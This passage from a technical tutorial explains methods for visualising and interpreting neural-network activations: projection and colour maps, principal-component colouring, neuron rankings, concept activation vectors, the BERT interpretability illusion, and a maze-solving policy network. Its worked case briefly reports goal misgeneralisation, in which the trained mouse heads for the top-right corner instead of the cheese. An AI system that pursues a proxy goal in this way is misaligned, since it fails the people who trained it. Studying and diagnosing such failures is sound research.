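Suppose the word vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. If the direction for French is (10, 1) and the direction for female is (10, −1), their ordinary cosine is 99/101 = 0.98, so maps of the two would look almost the same. Their causal inner product is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0, which makes them perpendicular.

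When Park and colleagues applied the formula to 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, most pairs were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as pairs of languages. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because directions in a space of many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and whitening can itself make them so, an objection that Yao and colleagues attribute to Golechha and others. Other formulas also meet the requirement, which leaves as many free numbers as there are dimensions. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1.

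Most colour maps use intermediate layers, which Park and colleagues did not study. Their argument does carry over to one part of a transformer, the attention step, in which tokens or patches exchange information. Attention compares vectors called queries with vectors called keys only through dot products. Yao and colleagues show that adjusting the weights can stretch the queries and shrink the keys to match without affecting the network's output. The same adjustment may change a cosine map of the keys. It does not affect the main activation vector that passes from layer to layer.

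Whitening an image layer also needs plenty of data. If the user computes C from 129 or fewer pixels in a 128-channel layer, whitening generally puts every pixel at the same distance from every other, whatever the image contains. One maze provides only 256 pixels, so C should come from many mazes. Centring is safer for a first map, along with standardising if a few channels are much larger than the rest.

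### From a score to a shade of red

A screen stores the red of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Three common rules for turning t into this number give p₁ three different shades:

| Pixel | Position t | Minimum to maximum | Clipped at the references | By rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| p₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| p₁ | 0.28 | 62 | 71 | 128 |
| b | 1 | 220 | 255 | 191 |
| p₂ | 1.16 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

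The first rule maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 255, with the rest scaled evenly between them, so p₁ gets 0.28/1.16 × 255 = 62. The second gives 0 to everything at or below a and 255 to everything at or above b, so p₁ gets 0.28 × 255 = 71. The third sorts the pixels and spaces them evenly, with ties sharing their average rank. p₁ is the middle pixel of five, so it gets 128.

Trim's published description of rgb-projection does not specify which of these rules is used, so someone trying to reproduce a published map would have to guess. According to the description, a pixel's redness depends on its position relative to the other pixels. That fits the first and third rules but not clipping at the references, which colours each pixel independently of the others.

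How much one extreme pixel changes the other colours depends on the rule. If we add a sixth pixel at t = 10, the minimum-to-maximum rule drops p₁ from 62 to 7 and b from 220 to 26, and every pixel except the new one looks black. Clipping at the references leaves p₁ at 71, and ranking moves it to 102. A common compromise is to clip at percentiles. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) scales each colour between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the scores, which in the maze layer would clip only two or three pixels at each end.

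Ranking handles extreme values best, but it uses the full range of colours for any direction, even one drawn at random. A layer of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 scores, and there are 256 shades of red, so without ties every shade appears exactly once, whether the scores run from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 0.001. A vivid rank-coloured map is therefore no evidence that the direction means anything. Minimum-to-maximum colouring has a milder form of this problem, since it always uses both ends of the scale but keeps the gaps between scores in proportion. Printing the range of scores next to either kind of map shows readers how large the differences are.

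Ranking, which image-processing researchers call histogram equalisation, is still useful when the scores bunch together. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the contrast a viewer sees between two neighbouring places is the difference in their values multiplied by how quickly the colour scale changes at those values. If most values fall in a narrow range, only that part of the scale matters. Taking the distribution of the data into account substantially changed their ranking of colour scales by how well viewers could tell the colours apart. It therefore helps to look at a histogram of a projection map's scores before choosing the rule for turning them into colours.

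When there are several panels, the user also has to decide whether they share a range. For their maps of patch lengths, Siméoni and colleagues computed one minimum and maximum per image, across all the training methods they were comparing. This suited a comparison of methods because the same shade means the same length in every map of one image, though not in maps of different images.

### Three directions at once

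Rgb-projection repeats the process for green and blue. If red and green always have the same value, their mixture runs from black to yellow, and if blue matches them too, the map is grey. If red and green scores instead have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, 95% of their variance lies along the line from black to yellow, leaving only 5% to separate red from green.

Scores along two perpendicular directions can still be correlated. If the cloud of points is long and thin and lies diagonally between the directions, the two scores rise and fall together. So the user should check the correlations between the scores as well as the cosines between the directions.

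One fix is to make the directions perpendicular by subtracting from each one the part it shares with those before it, but the result depends on their order. In the earlier example, the direction from a to the sunlit pixel b′ was v = (0.33, 0.67, 0.67), and its cosine with u was 0.73. If u comes first, red still shows u, and green shows (−0.16, 0.12, 0.98), which is almost entirely the third channel. If v comes first, green still shows v, and red shows (0.52, 0.46, −0.72). The red scores of a and p₃ are equal in the first order, as before, but are −0.9 and −6.0 in the second. A symmetric method changes all the directions as little as possible and does not depend on the order, but no colour then shows exactly the direction the user picked.

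Full green is also about ten times as bright as full blue on a standard screen, so a pattern in the direction assigned to blue is easy to miss. An easy check is to swap the colours and look again. Many colour-blind viewers, who include about one in twelve men of northern European descent, have trouble telling red from green. Using a separate map for each direction avoids both problems, but brings back some of the work of comparing images side by side.

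Few experiments have tested how well people read three-part colours directly. *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps on Ensembles* (2018) tested several ways of colouring nerve fibres in brain scans by their direction in space. For one test image, every participant answered correctly with two of the colourings, but only half did with a third. Directions in ordinary space are far more familiar than directions in a layer, so readers of an rgb-projection are unlikely to do better without a key.

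### Colour scales for one direction

A map of a single direction can use colour scales other than black to red. A sequential scale goes from light to dark, perhaps with a gradual change of hue. A diverging scale has a neutral colour in the middle and a different hue at each end. A rainbow scale passes through the spectrum.

Trim and Grayston used a diverging scale for their maze channels because it brings out both high and low activations. It also suits a line between two references, since both ends are meaningful. The neutral colour needs a definition, which could be the midpoint t = 0.5, the average pixel, or a dot product of zero. In the five-pixel example the average is at t = 0.49, close to the midpoint, but if nine-tenths of an image were background, the average would lie close to a. For similarity to one reference, a sequential scale makes more sense, unless negative similarities matter.

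Whichever type the user picks, equal steps in score should look like equal steps in colour. Otherwise, a smooth change in activations can look like a boundary. *A Testing Environment for Continuous Colormaps* (2020) gives an older definition of this evenness, which requires just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in colour that people can detect, to be constant along the scale. Duan and colleagues use colour spaces in which distance approximates perceived difference. They divide the distance between neighbouring colours by the step in value to get a speed. Its average measures how well people can tell the colours apart, and its variance measures how uneven the scale is.

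The usual advice is to avoid rainbows for this reason. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *CSE442 Color* add that rainbows are hard on colour-blind viewers and that hues have no natural order. The experimental evidence is more mixed, because people do better with different scales in different tasks:

- *Color Coding of Large Value Ranges Applied to Meteorological Data* (2022) asked people to read extreme values from weather maps. They were right 69% of the time with a rainbow, and only 10% with viridis, a popular and perceptually even scale from purple through green to yellow. The researchers' own design got 71%. The data spanned very large ranges, which is hard on a smooth scale.
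- *The Effect of Visual and Interactive Representations* reports an earlier comparison by Brewer and others, in which people read values more accurately from diverging scales than from sequential or rainbow-like ones.
- *A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021) sets two conclusions side by side. Liu and Heer found the rainbow worst for putting colours in order and wanted to drop it. Reda and others recommended it, or another scale with many hues, for reading values in finely varying data.

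The experiments most relevant to activation maps test how well people notice patterns. In *Rainbows Revisited*, Reda and Szafir (2020) had people pick the odd one out of four coloured fields, and people did better with scales that passed through many nameable colours. Reda then looked for a drawback in *Rainbow Colormaps*. Each test showed six fields, of which one differed from the rest in its overall layout and another in small local details, and the 68 participants could choose only one. When they picked one of these two, they chose the field with the different layout 87% of the time with a rainbow scale, 78% with a blue–orange diverging scale, 60% with viridis and 50% with a single-hue blue scale. Colourful scales thus drew attention to the overall layout at the expense of local detail. A second experiment gave a similar result with three scales that differed in their number of hues but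 had nearly the same brightness profile, so brightness was not the cause.

In a third experiment, participants could switch between the blue and the blue–orange scale. Those who switched often found the right field 64% of the time, compared with 38% for those who rarely switched. Participants chose whether to switch, and the frequent switchers also took longer, so part of the gap may be due to effort. Even so, switching is easy in an interactive tool. For a projection map, a diverging scale is good for seeing how the image divides into regions, and a single-hue scale is better for checking whether one patch differs slightly from its neighbours. Reda's fields were smooth and 200 pixels wide, so the percentages may not apply to a grid of 16 by 16 squares.

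### Sending principal components to red, green and blue

If the user has no references, the top three principal components of the centred activations can serve as the three directions, as in the DINOv3 pictures. These directions are perpendicular and their scores are uncorrelated, so the colours do not shrink to a narrow range. *ReCoCo* (2026) uses such pictures as evidence that its patch activations follow the outlines of objects more closely.

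The drawback is that nobody chooses what the colours mean, because the components follow whatever varies most in the data. In the five-pixel example, the first component is (−0.31, −0.49, 0.81), with most of its weight on the channel that the line from a to b leaves out. It puts p₃ at one end of the scale and a near the middle, although the two have the same colour on the map from a to b. *From Phase to Phenomenon* (2026) gives an example from a network trained to recognise how light scatters beneath a surface. The colours marked the veins in a piece of soap, but on an object that scattered light almost evenly everywhere, they looked like a map of which way the surface faced, because the activations also depended on the lighting.

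Recomputing the components also changes the colours. If we drop p₃ from the example, the first component turns by 23 degrees, but the other four pixels keep their positions on the line from a to b. *Another BRIXEL in the Wall* shows one image at several sizes in different colours, and notes in the caption that the components were recomputed for each size. The change in hue therefore doesn't mean that the network represents something different.

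The solution is to fit the components once for all the images that readers will compare. *vividRGB* (2026) takes equal samples from every version of an image, computes one mean and one set of components, and uses them for all versions. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) fits one set of components per model, over five images, so readers can compare colours between images but not between models. They can still compare how sharply each model's colours separate an object from its background.

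The same three components can be coloured in 48 ways, because each component can point in either direction, which gives eight combinations, and there are six ways to assign three components to three colours. Siméoni and colleagues tried all 48 and published the one they found "visually most compelling". All 48 pictures contain the same scores, so this choice is harmless as long as readers don't draw conclusions from the particular hues or from how striking the picture is.

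Scaling matters more. Many pictures stretch each component separately to the full range of its colour, as *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* does. In the five-pixel example, the three components account for 85%, 14% and 0.25% of the variance. Separate scaling gives the third component the full range of blue, just as it gives the first the full range of red, so a vivid blue boundary could reflect almost none of the variance. Stretching all three by the same factor would keep their relative sizes but make the third nearly invisible. Stating the percentages lets readers judge how much variation each colour represents.

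### What a caption has to state

A map's caption should give readers enough information to recompute the colours. For a single direction, it should state the layer, the references, the scoring formula and any centring or rescaling, including the data used to compute the means. It should also give the colour rule, the scores at both ends of the scale, the score at the neutral colour if there is one, and whether other panels share the range. For three directions, it should add the correlations between their scores and, if the user made the directions perpendicular, the order in which they were processed. For principal components, it should identify the images used to compute them and the share of variance each component explains.

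The processing also includes enlarging the grid. *LocaLeJEPA* enlarges a 16 by 16 grid to 512 by 512 by repeating each value, which keeps the squares visible. It then lays the result over the photograph at 55% opacity. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* blends neighbouring values instead. Blending looks better, but it creates smooth transitions and curved outlines that are not in the activations.

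For the running example, with the references as the ends of the scale, a sufficient caption would be:

*Five pixels of a three-channel layer. Red shows the position t on the line from background pixel a to object pixel b, computed from unscaled activations. Black is t ≤ 0 and full red is t ≥ 1. Scores run from 0 to 1.16, with one pixel beyond b. Largest distance from the line: 7, for p₃; distance from a to b: 5. One square per pixel, no blending.*

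## Ranking neurons and example inputs by a direction

Sentences and whole images have no grid to colour, so users usually sort them by score and look at the top ones, which helps them work out what the direction means. Users can also sort the layer's units to find which ones make up the direction, but this is useful only if individual units mean something themselves.

### Sorting units by component or by correlation

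A direction has one component for each unit, so the simplest ranking sorts the units by the absolute values of their components. The squares of the components add up to 1, so each square is that unit's share of the direction. In the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the earlier example, the second channel has a share of 64%, the first has 36% and the third has 0%.

The alternative is to run many inputs through the network, compute the projection score of each, and sort the units by how closely their activations track the score. The usual measure is correlation, which for unit i is

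corr(xᵢ, score) = (Cu)ᵢ / (σᵢ σ_score)

Here C is the covariance matrix of the units, and σᵢ and σ_score are the standard deviations of unit i and the score. If the units vary independently, the formula reduces to uᵢσᵢ / σ_score. A unit can then rank high because its component uᵢ is large or because it varies a lot.

The two orders can be nearly opposite. In this example the four units vary independently, and unit D varies 30 times as much as the others:

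| Unit | Component | Standard deviation | Share of the direction | Correlation with the score | Share of the score's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 81% | 0.28 | 8% |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 9% | 0.09 | 1% |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 9% | 0.09 | 1% |
| D | 0.1 | 30 | 1% | 0.95 | 90% |

Unit A has the largest weight in the direction, but unit D nearly always causes the change in score from one input to the next. If the user standardises the units first and computes the direction from the standardised values, ranking independent units by weight gives the same order as ranking them by how much they change the score across inputs.

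Real units are seldom independent, so correlation can rank a unit highly even when its component in the direction is zero. A fifth unit that always copied D, for example, would have a correlation of 0.95 with the score. A large component can also mislead. In the earlier two-channel example, the reading vector for "cat" has its largest component on the second channel, which only happiness affects. If cats and happiness are unrelated in the texts, that channel's correlation with the score is zero. A classifier normal tends towards the reading vector, so for such a normal, correlation is a better guide than component size to which units carry the feature.

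Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each of many learned directions in language models, lists both the units with the largest components in a direction and the units that correlate best with it. For one direction, the first list is 723, 372 and 113, and the second is 723, 162 and 113. Although two units appear in both lists, no single unit comes close to representing this direction. Each of the three largest components is only 0.11, or about 1% of the direction's squared length, so the top three together leave out more than 96% of it. A random direction in 768 dimensions, a common width for small language models, would typically have a largest component of about 0.11. The correlations are also only 0.11.

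### The case against reading single neurons

Knowing that a unit has a large share is of little use unless somebody can say what the unit responds to. For several years most researchers doubted this was possible. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

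The usual explanation is superposition. A network that represents more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept a direction spread over many neurons, as in the model by Garg and colleagues. Each neuron then contributes to many concepts, in a more or less arbitrary mix. On this view, a ranking of neurons is a list of meaningless coordinates, and the user should choose a direction instead. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports this for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The principal components of its activations gave explanations that were more complete and easier to interpret than those based on individual neurons.

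### The late-2026 case for neurons

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including some that Cammarata helped find. Early interpretability scores for neurons were low. In a 2023 Anthropic study, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

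Cammarata's newer figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor still considers. For example, an auditor could assign one job or three to a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

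Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call these inputs unrelated.

The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the method, applied to a Qwen model in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced what drove each neuron and what used its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a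 description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model was 95% accurate at telling random text from a passage that made the neuron fire. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles the description. In a harder test, simulating a neuron token by token from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

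In their Anthropic fellowship paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to the model's output instead of by what makes them fire. Each neuron in their models adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so they looked at which words that vector promotes. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, though it would seem to mix unrelated concepts if judged only by what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

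This differs from the question in the older studies. Someone who tried to name the "John" neuron from the texts that activate it would still be puzzled, and an existing automated description of it doesn't mention John. Anyone who uses a ranking of a language model's units should therefore check both what activates each unit and what it adds.

### What the dispute means for a list of units

Sparsity, meaning that only a few neurons matter for a given token, has the most outside evidence of any part of the case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into more interpretable directions. But a small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean,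 part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The ten readable neurons at the top of a ranking may therefore be a tiny part of what the model uses. The inneratom-ai study did not test whether each neuron has one job, and a separate labelling study of the 90% claim is planned.

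It also matters which units are ranked. The 2026 studies of language models examine the hidden units of a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each token separately between the attention steps. The network applies a nonlinear function to each of these units individually, so the axes of that space play a part in the computation. By contrast, apart from details of normalisation, somebody could rotate the axes of the main activation vector that passes from layer to layer, adjust the weights to match and leave the output unchanged, so there is less reason to expect any one of its coordinates to have a meaning. The units in the Neuronpedia example are coordinates of this main vector, so a 90% figure for MLP neurons is no reason to trust a ranking of these units.

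Channels in a convolutional network usually pass through a nonlinear function one at a time, like MLP neurons, but how easy they are to interpret depends on the network's design. Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception network were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If nobody has checked a network's channels, as with the maze solver, it makes sense to look at the grey tiles of the top few before naming them.

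Even when single neurons are interpretable, a direction that combines many of them can be a better detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Concept activation vectors and sorted images

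Ranking inputs uses the whole direction at once, so it avoids the question of what single units mean. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early method. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier trained on the two sets gives the concept activation vector. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 concept images from a search engine.

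Kim and colleagues join the activation vectors from all positions in a convolutional layer into one long vector, so each image gets a single score. For the maze layer, this vector would have 32,768 coordinates. Each position has its own coordinates, so stripes on the left of a picture activate different coordinates from stripes on the right. The concept pictures should therefore show stripes in various places.

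"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" checks that a vector matches its concept by sorting other images by their cosine similarity to it. With a vector for "CEO", the three highest-ranked pictures of stripes were all pinstripes, a pattern that suggests suits and ties. With a vector for "model women", the three highest-ranked pictures of neckties all showed women wearing them. Sorting can thus reveal confounds in the pictures used to define the concept.

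A classifier also produces a vector when the "concept" pictures are a random selection. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues test whether the vector has a consistent relation to the network's output. For a class such as "zebra", they compute for each zebra image

S = ∇h · v

where v is the concept activation vector and ∇h is the gradient of the zebra output h with respect to the layer's activations. S is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra output. The fraction of zebra images with a positive S is the TCAV score (testing with concept activation vectors). They then retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time. A t-test checks whether the average of the 500 scores differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests.

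The test rejects vectors whose effect changes with the choice of random pictures, but a vector with a very small effect can still pass. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.1/√500 = 0.0045. The average is then more than four standard errors from 0.5 and passes, although a step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for barely more than half of the zebras. All the runs also share the same concept pictures. Even a fixed set of 30 random pictures used in their place would have peculiarities that could push all 500 scores the same way. A useful check is therefore to try several such random sets and see whether the real concept gives a clearly more extreme score.

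The test also does not measure how well the vector sorts images. A vector that sorted pictures perfectly by stripes would still fail the test if the stripes had no effect on the zebra output.

### The illusion in BERT

The top-ranked examples can look convincing even when the direction is meaningless. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* while trying to name the neurons of BERT, an early language model from Google. They took 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded one 768-coordinate activation vector from the final layer. They then sorted the sentences by projection score and read the top ten.

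The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between datasets. In the Quora data, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Any one of these lists on its own would have justified a confident label for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were the top ten for some direction or a random selection.

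| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The comparison with random sentences shows that the annotators were not simply imagining patterns. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top ten is not evidence that the direction is special. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

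Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mostly by the shape of the cloud of points. BERT places similar sentences close together. The top ten sentences along any direction come from the far edge of the cloud on one side, so they are often neighbours and therefore similar. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences at the far edge differ from one source to another. It is better to rank each source separately and compare the lists, because the highest scores in a combined ranking may all come from a single source.

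If a direction represents a concept such as positivity, moving along it from any starting point should lead to increasingly positive sentences, not just to a cluster of them at one end. The researchers tested this by checking whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the whole ranking. About 27% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend in the novels and 23% in the question-answering passages, but only about 6% showed the same trend in both. If the trends in the two sources were unrelated, about 3% would do so by chance. Some directions in BERT therefore do seem to have a meaning that holds across sources, but most of the steady trends are specific to one source.

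### Reading the middle and the bottom

A user who sees only the top ten inputs cannot tell whether a property increases along the direction, belongs to a cluster that happens to lie at the far end, or is shared by nearly all the inputs. If nine of the top ten photographs have stripes, the user needs to know how many photographs in the middle of the ranking also have them. If eight out of ten do, stripes are common in the collection.

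Looking at the whole ranking instead of only the top can also change what we name a direction. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, generated images for evenly spaced points along directions in the first layer of Inception. Along one direction, vertical stripes became finer and finer. The top images alone would have suggested the name "fine vertical stripes", but the whole series showed that the direction measures how fine the stripes are. Along another direction, the images changed from dark-to-light edges at one end to light-to-dark edges at the other.

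The inputs at the bottom of a ranking can have something in common besides lacking what the top inputs share. In the vehicle classifier that Hoyt and Owen studied, trucks tended to score positively along the car direction at layer 30 but negatively by layer 46, while planes and ships scored near zero. Ranking by "car" at layer 46 therefore puts many trucks at the bottom, though they are the vehicles most easily confused with cars, and puts vehicles that have little to do with cars in the middle. Hoyt and Owen also ranked the members of a single class from most to least typical and found two very different kinds of sandal at the extremes.

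For a collection of 10,000 images, a user could reasonably look at the top ten, the bottom ten, and ten drawn at random from each of several bands in between. Dey and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since people notice the changes they already expect. It helps if someone else shuffles the groups and the user writes down what the images in each group have in common before learning which part of the ranking they came from. The user should then repeat this on a second collection, ideally from a different source.

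If the examples in the middle of a ranking fall between the two extremes, they suggest that the direction tracks a property that varies by degrees, like the fineness of stripes. A ranking by a single MLP neuron may look random in the middle and still be meaningful. Tigges and colleagues found that the neurons they studied had most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of activations. The two ends can also have different functions, so each needs its own description.

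## A worked case: colouring a maze-solving network

The maze solver from the opening section is good for comparing these maps because researchers have studied it with nearly all of them and the correct answer is known. Each maze contains one piece of cheese. The user knows exactly where it is, and can move it and remake the map.

### A mouse trained on cheese in one corner

The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It takes a picture of the maze and returns probabilities for moving the mouse up, down, left or right, or for staying put. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 mazes, rewarding it for reaching the cheese, which was always within the 5 by 5 squares in the top-right corner. They were studying goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the training mazes, heading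 for the corner nearly always brought the mouse close to the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces this kind of test to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger, and uses a version with the cheese in the top-left corner.

After training, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, collected about 5,200 mazes with a "decision square", a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances predicted whether it would with 82% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the fork to the cheese. The mouse's choice therefore depends on where the cheese is, so information about the cheese must pass through the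 middle of the network, where a map might show it.

### Grey tiles and saliency maps

Trim and Grayston began with the tiled display of single channels. In the first convolutional layer, the channels responded to walls, paths and corners. None stood out at the mouse or the cheese, although each has a colour found nowhere else in the maze. In a layer of the next block, several channels peaked just below the mouse, but still none peaked at the cheese. (The caption says these tiles identify the region around the cheese, but the text is clearly about the mouse.) Trim and Grayston suggested that training may never have required the network to represent the cheese separately from the corner, or that the layer's resolution may be too low.

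The saliency maps showed some influence from the cheese. In a maze with the cheese at the bottom left, the brightest areas were the mouse and a broad region in the top right, with only a faint response at the cheese. The network gave a 69% probability to moving right. In another maze, the area near the cheese was bright, but the mouse's first move was directly away from it. This can happen because saliency maps usually show how strongly a place influences the output, not the direction of that influence.

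### PixCol and the n-dimensional scatter plot

Trim and Grayston built two interactive tools for seeing all the channels of a layer together. The first, PixCol, colours each pixel according to the class that a clustering algorithm has already assigned to its activation vector. They tried hierarchical clustering, which starts with every pixel in its own class and repeatedly merges the closest classes, and k-means, which places a fixed number of centres and assigns each pixel to the nearest one. In the early layers, hierarchical clustering gave classes with clear meanings, while k-means tended to split natural groups.

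PixCol then displays two pictures. The left one is a reference, such as the maze image or an earlier layer that the user has already coloured. The right one is the new layer, which starts all black. When the user hovers over a pixel, every pixel in its class turns white, and the user compares these with the reference to work out what the pixels in the class have in common. The user can then click to colour the class and type to label it. The finished picture can serve as the reference for the next layer.

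These colours carry less information than those of a projection map. The user picks them freely, so two classes in similar shades may be far apart in activation space, and a single colour can hide a class that is really two. The user can check for both problems with the second tool, an n-dimensional scatter plot called NDSP. It shows each pixel as a point, coloured by class, and the user rotates the cloud by dragging the centroid of selected points, as described earlier. The user can hide most of the classes, select points that seem to be in the wrong one, move them and send the corrected classes back to PixCol. Sorting all the pixels by hand this way is possible, but it took a lot of effort and introduced new mistakes in 64 dimensions. Trim and Grayston recommend letting the algorithm sort the pixels first and then correcting its result.

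### Four classes for every corner

The method worked best on the first convolutional layer, which has 64 channels. Every class there had to do with the mouse, the cheese, a corner or a straight stretch of wall or path. Trim and Grayston found exactly four classes for each of the eight types of corner (inner or outer, top or bottom, left or right).

At first the outer bottom-left corners did not fit the pattern, because the algorithm had merged clusters that were very close together. Trim and Grayston noticed the gap in PixCol, isolated the clusters in NDSP and moved the misclassified pixels into a new class, which completed the corners. The correction looks right, since the scatter plot showed separate clusters. But they looked for a mistake because the pattern was incomplete, and checking only the exceptions to a pattern will produce a tidier result than the data justify.

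In this case, the layer's 3 by 3 window gives an independent reason to expect four, as Trim and Grayston suggest and the geometry supports. A corner is a point where grid lines cross, and a 3 by 3 window has exactly four such points in its interior. If the corner falls on the window's border or outside it, the window contains only a straight edge or a flat colour. So each corner lies inside four windows, at a different position in each.

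In the first layer, a pixel's activation vector depends only on the 27 numbers in its window, so pixels with identical windows have identical vectors whatever the weights are. A first layer with random weights would generally produce the same four classes per corner, so the network did not learn them. The outer edges of the maze also had their own classes, probably because of the zeros beyond the border.

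PixCol helped its makers discover that some walls in the network's input were thicker than others. They looked more closely at the input because some of the wall classes were small and appeared in odd places. The maze has 25 squares on a side and the picture has 64 pixels, so each square would need to be 2.56 pixels wide and has to be drawn with either two or three.

The mouse was the hardest thing to classify. Its pixels lay far out on all sides of the cloud instead of clustering. Hierarchical clustering put each one in its own class, and k-means spread them among unrelated classes. Trim and Grayston wondered whether this was because there are so few mouse pixels or because the network uses the mouse differently. The small number of pixels seems sufficient to explain it. The mouse covers about 3 by 3 pixels, so roughly 25 windows contain some part of it, each a different part. One maze therefore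 supplies only one example of each view of the mouse, compared with dozens of each view of a corner. The cheese had the same problem to a lesser degree.

However, Trim and Grayston could rotate the scatter plot so that all the mouse pixels came together on one side. This means that they share a direction even though they do not form a cluster, which is exactly the situation in which a projection map works and a cluster map fails. (It is weak evidence here, because with so few points and so many dimensions there is nearly always some direction that gathers them.)

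### Clusters that dissolve

The next layer they examined comes after a step that halves the width and height of the grid. The separate classes for floor and inner wall had disappeared, and the class for upper right corners had drifted away from the corners in the reference picture. The area related to the mouse had grown. Trim and Grayston saw what might be the start of a flood fill, a method that solves a maze by spreading outward from one point along every open path, with "mouse goes right" spreading along one path and "mouse goes up" along another. They call these concepts fuzzy. The window sizes also limit how far any flood fill could have got at this layer, since each pixel depends on about 9 by 9 pixels of the picture, or three and a half maze squares, and the mouse can't have affected anything more than about two squares away.

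The third layer is the halfway layer from the opening section. Hierarchical clustering failed here, putting many of the pixels into one large class and each remaining pixel in a class of its own. K-means and manual sorting produced pictures with several colours, but these looked like noise, except for a hint that the mouse was separating some pixels from the rest.

Part of the reason may be the number of dimensions. If the 128 channels varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, two pixels would typically be 16 apart, by the earlier noise calculation, and nearly all pairs would be between 13 and 19 apart. When all pixels are about equally far from each other, the algorithm has no gaps along which to divide them. Real channels are correlated, which weakens the effect, but 256 pixels from one maze are still very few for so many dimensions. Trim and Grayston suggest other possibilities,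 for example that the network has discarded details it no longer needs, such as short dead ends.

It is also unclear which layer the pictures show. The text names block2.res1.resadd, but the captions name block2.res1.conv1. Both are in the same residual block, a group of layers whose output the network adds to the block's input. The first is that sum and the second is an intermediate step, so channel 55 is not the same in both.

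### Rgb-projection and the hyperbrush

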